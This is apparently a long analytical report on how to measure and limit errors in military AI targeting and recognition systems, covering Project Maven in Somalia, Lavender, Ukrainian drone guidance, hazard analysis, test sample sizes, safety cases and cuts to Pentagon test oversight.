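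Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis but was not wrong. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Its model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, and clinicians miss some cases. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed scores produced after a clinician had acted. An army would have the same problem as Epic if it counted a target as correct because an analyst had approved it.

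Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had first tuned it on its own patients. The new version did better than the old one at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the model found 60% of sepsis cases.

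| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Michigan would have missed more of its sepsis cases if it had used Emory's threshold of 37. Both are American health systems running the same product after local tuning, and no opponent was trying to fool it.

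The result also depends on what counts as one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for the new version of the sepsis model when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when every prediction counts. Precision falls from 14.5% to about 4%. Testers of video software can likewise score it on every frame or on every vehicle.

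Hospitals learn what happened to most of the patients the model did not flag, so researchers can count false negatives as well as false positives. Wong and colleagues, however, could not count patients whose sepsis nobody treated. Armies often get far less feedback, as Sullivan argues, and they publish little of what they get.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In December 2017, Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that later produced the Maven Smart System, brought image-recognition software to Somalia to find people and vehicles in drone video. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, compared alleged American strikes there in the two years before and the two years after. The counts below come from Airwars, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

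| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths per strike rose by about a third, but the number of strikes more than doubled. At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 reflect the larger number of strikes and 19 the higher rate.

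The higher rate could be partly due to chance. About nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) were harmful, compared with about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the true share of harmful strikes had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap this wide roughly one time in four.

A change in the rules makes it impossible to attribute the rise to Maven. The Intercept (2020) reports that in March 2017, nine months before the software arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. That removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. Donald Bolduc, who then headed US special operations in Africa, told the publication that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". Bot Mutiny adds that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and that the military made more use of private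 contractors. These changes could have led to more strikes, and to more civilian harm per strike, without any new software.

The old rules applied for about 15 of the 24 months before Maven arrived, and the new rules applied for the rest of that time and the whole period after. A fairer comparison would set only the last nine months before Maven against the period after it. The published totals do not separate out those nine months, which may include too few strikes to be informative.

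It is also unclear how much anyone used the software. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), recounts that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson explains that the software judged each frame of video separately, so its marks flickered on and off, and that it marked far too many things. The operators tried again after a specialist in drone video came to help. Maven may therefore have been involved in only some of the 153 strikes, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

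Shabibi's headline suggests a stronger link than he claims in the article. He writes that establishing AI's role in civilian harm is "nigh impossible" with so little disclosure, and concludes only that no evidence supports the claim that Maven reduced harm. He is correct, but these data could easily hide a benefit. For example, if the looser rules had raised the share of harmful strikes by 60% and Maven had then cut that share by 10%, it would still have risen from 14% to about 21%.

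The death counts are disputed too. An archived page of Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions killed 91 to 167 civilians, while US forces have confirmed five deaths. The lower estimate is below the 104 deaths in Shabibi's four years, so Airwars must have revised its records or used different criteria. An error rate based on the military's figure would be at least 18 times lower than one based on Airwars' estimates. Neither count separates people the military mistook for fighters from bystanders killed in strikes on actual fighters.

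Repeating the analysis for current strikes would be harder because US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

Maven's role is known in one strike, which took place in Syria in October 2019 during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

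If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and people made the mistake of treating it as hostile. An accuracy test would count the detection as a success, although the men might have got home if the software had also missed them.

### Maven's measured accuracy

The published accuracy figures for Maven are old and vary widely. Defense One reported on a first trial in the Middle East in December 2017 (reposted by the blog Deep Blue Horizon, 2017). The software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% after just over a week and several updates. But Manson's book, as cited by Bot Mutiny, puts the first models' accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%. Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong.

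These figures may all be accurate, since the places differed and the software was changing from week to week. They may also measure different things. If more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, its precision was below 50%, but the other percentages could be precision, recall or a mixture.

*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises Bloomberg's 2024 reporting that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's training data emphasised deserts, and its success rate fell in other environments. Snow would probably be among the worst environments for it, given how badly imitation snow affected the models that van Woerden and colleagues tested.

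The analysts' 24-point lead applies only to images they look at, and they can't look at most of them. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. Suppose a day's footage contains 1,000 military vehicles and the analysts have time to review a tenth of it. If they recognise 84% of the vehicles in that tenth, they find 84. Software that searches all the footage and recognises 60% of the vehicles finds 600. If analysts then check the software's reports and recognise 84% of the real vehicles among them, 504 remain.

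Software can therefore be worse than people on each image and still miss far less overall. But at the same false-positive rate, searching ten times as much footage also produces ten times as many false alarms. The 2024 figures don't include that rate, so they can't be used to estimate how many civilian vehicles would be on the list with the 504.

Newer models are probably more accurate, but officials have since reported other measures. In 2025 Vice Admiral Whitworth, head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then ran Maven's image recognition, called distinguishing combatants from non-combatants the most vital thing in targeting. But he said the best way to measure a year's progress was "how quickly you're running inference", meaning how fast the models process images (Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). The processing delay had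 fallen by 80% in a year. Whitworth also announced that the agency had accredited two models, one of them for Maven, but gave no error rate for either.

The other public figures also measure output. CSIS repeats an assessment that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Kraus writes that the 18th Airborne Corps, with Maven's help, once passed 267 possible targets to Ukraine in a day. An officer quoted in Manson's book described approving the software's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." None of these accounts gives the share of targets that turned out to be wrong.

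### The figures for Lavender and Ukrainian drones

The error rate of roughly 10% for Israel's Lavender comes from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972. The publication reported that about two weeks into the war in Gaza, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They concluded that it was right about a person's links to Hamas 90% of the time, and the army then approved its wide use. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify people as militants.

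If the account is accurate, someone measured the system in use, and the public record shows no such measurement for most military AI. This check measures precision, so it doesn't count any militants Lavender missed. With a sample of 300 people, the true share of wrong names could plausibly be between 7% and 13%. The result would also apply only to the confidence threshold used at the time, since lowering the threshold to produce more names would normally add weaker cases.

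A larger uncertainty is whether the staff's own judgments were correct. They presumably judged each person from intelligence files, some of which Lavender may also have used. If a file wrongly linked a man to Hamas, both the software and the person checking it could make the same mistake, and the name would count as correct. Epic's reliance on billing records caused a similar problem. The real error rate could therefore be well above 10%. In addition, a link to Hamas does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

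War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, reports that AI raised the strike accuracy of Ukrainian first-person-view drones from 30–50% to around 80%. A pilot steers these drones by watching video from the drone's camera. If jamming cuts the pilot's link, machine guidance can keep the drone on its target. The article does not explain who counted the strikes or whether the drones with and without AI flew against similar targets. If pilots used machine guidance mainly on vehicles in plain view, some of the improvement would come from the choice of targets.

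No comparable hit rate is public for 2026. The nearest figure is an estimate by Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. Finding a hidden target is a different task from staying on one that a pilot has already picked, so this estimate does not contradict the 80%.

A hit rate also doesn't show whether the target was the right one. Suppose pilots mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one in 5% of their choices. At a hit rate of 40%, 100 drones hit 38 military vehicles and two civilian ones. If guidance raises the hit rate to 80%, they hit 76 military vehicles and four civilian ones, so the share of hits that are mistakes stays the same. Guidance may still protect civilians near the target, because fewer drones go astray, and an army that needs only 38 military hits can send half as many drones. Two Ukrainian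 pilots quoted by War Room want people to keep choosing the targets, and one accepts AI help with targeting only after a person has identified the threat.

### Whether AI makes fewer errors than people

Manson writes, in a passage published by Breaking Defense, that supporters of military AI argue its precision will reduce deaths among civilians and friendly forces. Their best argument is that people make terrible mistakes without it. Kraus describes a Maven team member who blamed the deaths of ten civilians in a 2021 American strike in Kabul on delays in putting AI on drone cameras. That strike did not involve Maven. Another team member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human" and said an algorithm would never have taken that shot.

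Taken literally, that is false, since Maven did worse than the 18th Airborne Corps' analysts on the images in the tests reported in 2024. There is some support for a more careful version, that people with software make fewer mistakes than people without it. In an early raid, Maven spotted someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. But people had also missed the vehicle in Syria, and finding it may have led to the deaths of two civilians. Better detection reduces civilian deaths only if it finds civilians as well as targets and someone acts on what it finds.

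The Kabul argument also leaves out cases where people were right and software would have misled them, because it counts only cases where people failed. A Google engineer who had opposed the company's work on Maven complained to Manson, "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how."

A fair test would compare strikes planned with and without the software under the same rules, in the same region and against the same enemy. Ideally, headquarters would get the software in random order. Investigators who did not know which strikes had used it would then establish who had been hit. They would need to count real targets missed as well as civilians harmed. Because the software may lead to more strikes, they would also need to report totals as well as rates.

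If 20% of strikes harmed civilians without the software and 15% did with it, such a test would need about 900 strikes in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Shabibi's analysis covers 217 strikes in all.

The American campaign in Iran was large enough for a comparison, but *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the campaign's 13,500 strikes, including, by some accounts, the one on the school in Minab. That leaves hardly any strikes without Maven to compare them with. Researchers could use strikes from earlier American wars, but those wars had different enemies, weapons and rules, so the comparison would have the same weakness as the one in Somalia.

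By the end of 2018, Maven had reached more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, according to Kraus. This early expansion offered a better opportunity, because analysts could have compared sites that already had the software with similar sites still waiting for it. No such comparison is public, and the programme has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years.

The military may hold the necessary data. Manson told Hendrix that, according to people she had spoken to, Maven tags every piece of data so that investigators could later trace how a decision was made. Those tags could identify the strikes that relied on Maven, but independent investigators would still have to find out who was hit.

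Testers could run a smaller experiment, without putting anyone at risk, on old drone footage in which they know what each object was. They would give the footage to analysts working alone, to software working alone, and to analysts using the software. The tests reported in 2024 covered the first two, but no published figure covers analysts using Maven.

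## Methods for finding errors before a system is used

Engineers can look for a system's errors by analyzing how it could go wrong or by testing it on cases with known answers. Analysis can cover situations for which nobody has data, but only testing produces an error rate, and that rate covers only the situations the testers thought to include.

### Hazard analysis

In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail, the causes, the effect on the whole system and how someone would notice the failure. They often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. A fogged drone lens might score 7, 5 and 2, which gives 70, because the operator can see the fog. A software fault that scores 7, 3 and 9 gets 189, so it comes first because it is harder to detect, even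 though it is less likely.

The method suits parts that fail in a few known ways, such as lenses and cables. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch research institute TNO, argues that engineers need to rethink some of the method for learned models, because nobody can try every possible input. "The recogniser misses a vehicle" is a valid entry in the list, but it doesn't specify which vehicles the recogniser misses.

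System-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts with instructions instead of parts. It treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a person or a program gives an instruction that is unsafe in the circumstances, even though every part may be working. Engineers go through four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the situations that could lead to them.
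2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each activity, and what information comes back.
3. Ask when each control action would be unsafe.
4. Work out why it might happen anyway.

In a hypothetical example, a decision support system ranks the sites in a database and recommends targets. A planner makes a strike list from the recommendations, and a commander approves it. One eight-year-old record describes a building as a fuel depot, but the building became a clinic three years ago.

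The loss to prevent is civilian deaths, and the dangerous situation is an approved strike on a site that civilians are using. In the third step, engineers check each control action against four standard ways it could be unsafe.

| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Happens when it should not | The software recommends striking the clinic |
| Does not happen when it should | The software does not request new images of a site with an eight-year-old record |
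| Happens too early, too late or in the wrong order | The warning about the record's age reaches the planner after the commander has approved the list |
| Stops too soon or goes on too long | The site stays on the list after an analyst has reported the clinic |

The fourth step is to look for causes in the information each action is based on. Analysts who notice the clinic in new images may record it in a separate program that doesn't update the database. The ranking may give an eight-year-old record the same weight as one from last week. The planner may assume that every recommended site has passed a recent check, while the database staff assume that checking is the planner's job.

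Each cause leads to a testable requirement. For example, the software must not recommend a site unless an analyst has confirmed its use in the past 90 days, and it must suspend the recommendation within a day if a change of use is reported. The planner's screen must show the date and source of the record, so that the recommendation doesn't look like independent confirmation. Testers could then plant 50 outdated records in an exercise and count how many reach the commander.

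No part failed in this example. The database returned what it contained, and the ranking followed its rules. A team checking the parts one by one could still have listed "record out of date" as a database failure, so the two methods overlap. The control diagram has the advantage of making the team ask how a correction would reach the software. But a team that left the analysts' separate program off the diagram would miss the broken link. The method also gives no probabilities. Such an example is easy to design after the Minab strike, in which a similar gap left a school on a target list, so it doesn't show that the analysis would have found the gap beforehand.

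### Failure modes in air and missile defence

Five students at the US Naval Postgraduate School (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) applied hazard analysis to AI that would advise crews on air and missile defence. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* examines three scenarios by combining lists of failure modes with fault trees, diagrams that start from an accident and branch backwards into its possible causes.

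| Scenario | Main problem | Failure modes | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ballistic missile approaches the United States | The crew's procedures and the AI's recommendation conflict | 13 | Moderate |
| A small swarm of drones attacks a destroyer | The AI has seen only harmless swarms and does not recognise the threat | 9 | High |
| Bombers and cruise missiles threaten an airfield | AI systems at two levels of command recommend different targets | 7 | High |

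Of the 29 failure modes, 19 involved a fault in how a system operated or worked with other systems, 15 involved the AI's programming, eight involved the crew's interaction with it and two involved an attack on it. Some belong to more than one type. All 29 affected the stage at which the crew and the software share information and choose a response, while only six also affected how the threat was sensed. Testing the recogniser alone would therefore miss most of the failure modes, which is a good reason to test the software together with its crew and communications.

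In the destroyer scenario, an opponent could cause the error on purpose by sending harmless swarms until the software learned to ignore them. Cruz and colleagues recommend updating the training data about once a month. That would help if the opponent's tactics had changed, but it could make this error worse, because the new data would include the harmless swarms.

The risk ratings are less reliable than the list. The team had no working system to test and relied partly on its members' experience, which included jobs at the Missile Defense Agency. It also rated the likelihood of the problem in the airfield scenario as low in one passage of the report and medium-high in the final assessment.

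### How many tests are enough

Suppose an army will accept a recogniser only if it is wrong less than once in 1,000 cases. If its true error rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of completing n independent trials without an error would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 2,995 trials. The army therefore needs about 3,000 error-free trials to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. For other small error rates, dividing three by the rate gives the approximate number of trials needed.

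One error during the test raises the number of trials needed to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. Even a recogniser that is wrong once in 2,000 cases, twice as good as the army requires, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. At one error in 10,000, the chance is 74%. To pass reliably, developers need either a much better system than the army asked for or a much longer test.

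The trials also have to be independent. If 3,000 images come from 30 flights, and the recogniser tends to get all the images from a flight right or all of them wrong, the test is closer to 30 trials. Thirty trials without a failure show only that the error rate is below about 10%.

Developers of driverless cars have the same problem on a larger scale. Severe crashes are so rare that demonstrating a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, according to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites a study that compared Waymo cars' crashes over 7.14 million miles without a human driver with estimates for human drivers. That comparison depends on matching the roads, places and conditions. Waymo can test its cars in the traffic they are meant for, whereas an army has to do most of its testing before the war.

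Lin and colleagues also warn against treating any large set of records as a test. California used to require companies to report how often automated driving disengaged in their test cars. A company could have a low rate because its cars drove well or because it tested them on easy roads. Records from military exercises could mislead in the same way if the exercise area contains few civilians or the opposing side uses familiar tactics.

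### Splitting the results by conditions

A test result holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. In a hypothetical test, a recogniser classifies 3,000 independent images without an error, but almost all of them show clear weather.

| Conditions | Trials without an error | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Clear weather | 2,900 | 0.1% |
| Rain | 90 | 3.3% |
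| Snow | 10 | 26% |

An army preparing for a winter campaign could buy this recogniser because of the result in the top row, even though the test does not rule out an error in one of every four snowy images.

Four kinds of terrain, five kinds of weather and three viewing angles make 60 combinations. Testing each with 3,000 independent cases would require 180,000 cases. Testers are unlikely to have that many with known answers, so someone has to decide which combinations matter most. Hazard analysis can help by identifying where an error would do the most harm. Combinations without enough tests should be excluded from the system's operating conditions, which are the stated places, sensors, weather and tasks for which its results are meant to hold. Excluding them protects people only if monitoring after fielding shows when the system has left those conditions.

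Technology readiness levels, the Pentagon's usual measure of maturity, are a poor substitute for testing across many scenarios. They run from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in operation. Browne and Bailey note that an AI system could reach level 7 by working as a prototype in an operational environment and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They want evidence from many scenarios, including false-positive and false-negative rates, and a separate check that the data suit the mission. They accept that running thousands of test cases could slow deployment, but think the potential consequences of failure in combat justify the delay.

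### Searching for groups of errors

An error slice is a describable group of inputs, such as vehicles in snow, on which a model fails more often than average. Testers can split results by weather only if they suspect that weather matters, so they use error slice discovery to look for groups that nobody has thought of. Without software, they have to look through the errors by hand for a pattern.

Alblas and colleagues tried to speed this up with vision-language models, which connect images with text. Their method has five steps:

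1. Run the classifier on a set of test images and mark each answer as right or wrong.
2. Use a vision-language model to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar numbers.
3. Average the numbers for each class, such as all beagles, and subtract that average from every image in the class. This should remove most of the information about the dog and leave its surroundings.
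4. Simplify the remaining numbers and group the images that are still similar.
5. Give ten images from each group to a generative model, in this case GPT-5 mini, and ask it to describe what they have in common in up to five words.

Testers can then compare the classifier's accuracy across the groups. A group with low accuracy and a clear description suggests what to fix.

The researchers began with 887 photographs from a collection of 93 dog breeds. The classifier got 90% of them right. The method produced nine groups, including puppies, dogs in snow and dogs on furniture, but left 53% of the photographs ungrouped. The classifier did worst on a group of 14 photographs with blur and cluttered backgrounds, getting ten right (71%). A classifier with 90% accuracy would do this badly on 14 random photographs about 4% of the time, and this could have happened in any of the nine groups, so the low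 score may be due to chance.

Next, the researchers planted a fault in every photograph by adding imitation snow, imitation rain, motion blur, vertical bars or a solid edge. Accuracy fell to 38%. The method sorted the photographs into three groups, one with snow and rain, one with blur and the solid edge, and one with most of the bars. Descriptions such as "noise-overlay" and "vertical occlusion" fitted well, though the model wrongly added "indoor" to the group with blur. Mild alterations ended up in the same groups as severe ones, which suggests that the method can detect subtle faults. But because every photograph had a fault, the experiment doesn't show whether the method could find a rare fault among thousands of clean images.

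The military test used 289 pictures of vehicles from three public videos of Ukraine. The classifier was a Perception Encoder model without fine-tuning, from the same family as those in the occlusion study by van Woerden and colleagues. It scored 81% on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. The group results imply an overall accuracy of about 78%, but that figure does not show that the classifier was wrong on more than half the pictures from the second video.

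The method found that weakness. One group, on which the classifier scored 44%, consisted almost entirely of images from the second video. But its description, "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", left out the obviously poor picture quality. Many of the other descriptions overlapped, repeating snow, lighting and occlusion. Because the groups largely matched the videos, testers could have learned as much by scoring each video separately.

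When the researchers combined these images with two other military collections, for 2,197 images in total, most of the 22 groups contained images from only one collection. The usual measure of how distinct the groups are was also misleading. On a scale from −1 to 1, the groups from Ukraine scored 0.83 and those from the unaltered dog photographs scored 0.67, although the dog groups were more useful.

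So the tool for finding transfer errors was itself weaker in the military domain. Subtracting the class average largely removed the grouping by breed from the dog photographs but barely changed the pictures from Ukraine. Alblas and colleagues suspect that vision-language models are trained on fewer images of military vehicles than of dogs, and that the vehicles appear in less varied surroundings. The experiments could not separate these two causes. A third possible cause is that the team used the same Perception Encoder model to classify the vehicles and to produce the numbers in the second step. Images that were hard for the model to classify may also have made the search for its errors less reliable.

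Three videos are too few to show how the method would perform on military images in general. Alblas and colleagues suggest subtracting the average for each video instead of each class, which might reveal differences within a video. For now, they recommend using the method to help human analysts, who would still have to inspect the images.

### Safety cases and the dispute over thresholds

A safety case combines hazard analysis and test results into an argument for using a system. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one particular use in one specified setting. Regulators often base their approval on a safety case.

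Developers might build software that blocks a strike if the target is on a list of schools and hospitals. Their main claim might be that it lets through fewer than one in 1,000 attempted strikes on listed sites in a given region. To support this, they would have to argue that the coordinates are correct, that the software detects a match and that nobody can bypass the block. Their evidence might include a survey of the sites and 3,000 simulated strikes without a failure.

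Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the claim or the evidence for it. For example, a school that opened last month may not be on the list. The claim would still be true, because it covers only listed sites, but the software would allow a strike on the school. The developers would have to widen the claim and show how new schools get onto the list.

The limit of one in 1,000 also needs a justification. Engineers often take such limits from safety integrity levels, which specify how often a protective function may fail when needed. The last column of the table applies the earlier formula to the highest failure rate allowed at each level.

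| Safety integrity level | Permitted failure rate | Trials without a failure needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 29,956 |

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that foundation models must meet existing defence standards like any other military system. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that experts in a democracy should estimate a technology's risks, but society should decide how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West say AI companies now do both. For example, they criticise Google DeepMind for using safety cases to set a safety target, when a safety case should show that a system meets a target someone else has set.

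They also reject general benchmarks as evidence. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, a model's score on puzzles is weak evidence that it can summarise intelligence or help choose targets. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf said that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the four companies that had just won Pentagon contracts, would probably fall short of the usual thresholds for critical military uses. She based this on public information, not on a test of a military application.

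This position is hard to apply because many of these uses have no agreed threshold for acceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge this and say that agreeing on one can take years or decades. Existing standards can require a developer to identify hazards and prove its claims, but they don't set how many wrong targets a commander may accept from a language model.

Human performance is an obvious choice for the threshold, but Khlaaf and Myers West reject it because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, would instead keep any model out of targeting until someone has measured its accuracy against that of human analysts. The comparison seems necessary, since an army that rejects the software will still have people choosing targets. But it isn't sufficient, because software with fewer errors overall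 could make new kinds of errors that reviewers don't know to look for.

Others worry more about delay. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office in May 2025. He called some of its work "redundant" and "nonessential" and said it slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. Former officials agreed that the cuts could speed up fielding but warned that they could remove critical independent oversight.

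Delaying a new system to test it can lead to more deaths if the system is better than the old one. Suppose a staff picks ten wrong targets a month, and new software has a 90% chance of reducing that to five and a 10% chance of raising it to 30 because of a hidden fault. Using the software at once gives an expected 7.5 wrong targets a month. If the staff first runs a three-month test that is certain to find any fault, the number stays at ten during the test. It then falls to an expected 5.5, because the staff would keep its old methods if the software turned out to be faulty. Compared with immediate use, testing leads to 7.5 more wrong targets over the three months, then two fewer each month. The test is worth doing only if the fault would otherwise go unnoticed for about seven months or more.

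The case for fielding a system quickly is therefore strongest where users find out about errors soon, as they might with a tool that schedules flights. It is weakest in targeting, where an army may never learn whom it hit. A longer test would be justified only if errors would otherwise go undetected for longer, and a test that sometimes missed the fault would be worth less.

Kane and Chaudhry partly accept the argument for speed. They say many of the Pentagon's barriers to AI were long overdue for removal, and they would shorten the cybersecurity review that a program must pass before it runs on a military network. Approval can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model several times. But they would not relax the separate check of whether the model does what its vendor claims. They also expect good tests to speed up adoption, because commanders avoid systems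 they don't trust.

Shanahan, Project Maven's first leader, similarly told DefenseScoop that he supported people experimenting with the models, but that operational use requires evidence from both the companies' tests and the government's own. He added that the government could do much more if it had the model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights.

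### Who does the testing

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Hegseth cut, independently checks whether new American weapons work as intended before troops receive them. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the reorganisation cut its staff by about 74% and its budget by almost 80%. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. Kane and Chaudhry describe the staff cut as roughly half, so they may be counting different staff.

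The testing office's civilian posts had recovered to 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The testing office oversaw 265 programmes in the 2024 financial year and 173 in 2025. It had about two programmes for each civilian post before the cut and nearly four in early 2026. Several factors led it to oversee fewer programmes, so the staff cut may not explain all of the reduction.

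GAO's auditors found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. They warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls" (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). Coverage of fast-track programmes is especially thin, with the office overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 in February 2026 (Defense News, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026).

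These figures cover weapons of all kinds and don't show that the cut caused any particular AI error to be missed. The armed services also have their own test organisations, and some classified programmes may test their software well. Outsiders will find it harder to tell whether they do, because the Pentagon has stopped publishing its weapons testing reports. Terrill (2026) reported this in August in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

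The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI is smaller still. As of February 2026, it had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Kane and Chaudhry report that it began developing clearer test procedures that spring but then lost staff. Congress had also authorised a protected environment for testing AI, a team to evaluate models and a committee to decide who is accountable for them. By August 2026, the deadlines for all three had passed, and the Pentagon had set up none of them.

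The Pentagon requires its organisations to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. To finish 3,000 independent trials in each of 20 conditions in that time, testers would have to run and check 2,000 a day, then start again with the next model. They could reuse the questions only if the developer had not trained the new model on them. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon instead relies on benchmarks supplied by the vendors. They want Congress to pay universities and federally funded research centres to test each new version on classified data and to measure how carefully operators check its output at wartime speed.

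The Dutch research organisation TNO tested vision-language models on images from STORE, a project financed by the European Defence Fund that is building a shared database for military image recognition. Project teams filmed military and civilian vehicles from drones and from the ground, in snow near Kongsberg in Norway and in milder, rainier weather at Fontevraud in France. Because the images are not public, the models can't have learned from them, so a good score would not simply reflect memory.

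The images TNO took from STORE came from 80 videos at two locations, far too few to cover the combinations of terrain, weather and angle that a European army might face. TNO's study was research, not an official approval test, so it isn't evidence that the Dutch armed forces check their systems more thoroughly than the Americans do. But it shows that allied countries can share the cost of collecting test data, which would also help the Pentagon, though running the tests would still require staff.

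## Methods for detecting and limiting errors during operations

No test before a war covers every place, season and opponent, so an army also needs ways to catch errors while a system is in use. Software can check whether a new image resembles the system's training data and withhold a result when confidence is low. Over days or weeks, the system's owners can estimate whether accuracy is falling and, if it is, retrain the system. Commanders can restrict its use, and crews can report its mistakes. Researchers have tested some of these methods on military images, but others are still proposals.

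### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Hodge and colleagues use the example of a traffic-sign reader in a car designed for Europe. The system could misread a Chinese sign because it was designed only for European ones, a rare European sign because the training images included too few examples, or a common sign because the system was poorly trained. A detector that compares new images with the training data could catch the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare European one, but it would have no basis for flagging the common sign, which resembles images in that data.

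Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for US Navy and Air Force laboratories, tested such a detector on radar images of ten types of military vehicle in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. It calculates a score in four steps:

1. Feed the new image to the recogniser and take the 256 numbers in the last layer before its answer.
2. Scale those numbers to a standard length, so that only their proportions matter.
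3. Do the same for a set of reference images that resemble the training data.
4. Measure the distance from the new image to the nearest reference image. The larger the distance, the less familiar the image.

The researchers measured the distance from each reference image to its nearest neighbour and set the threshold so that 99% of these distances fell below it. The detector should therefore wrongly flag about 1% of familiar images, or about 100 a day for a system that examines 10,000 a day.

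The team trained the recogniser 50 times on simulated radar images with heavy random noise added, each time from a different random starting point. It then studied four of the models closely, and the table gives the lowest and highest figures among them.

| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
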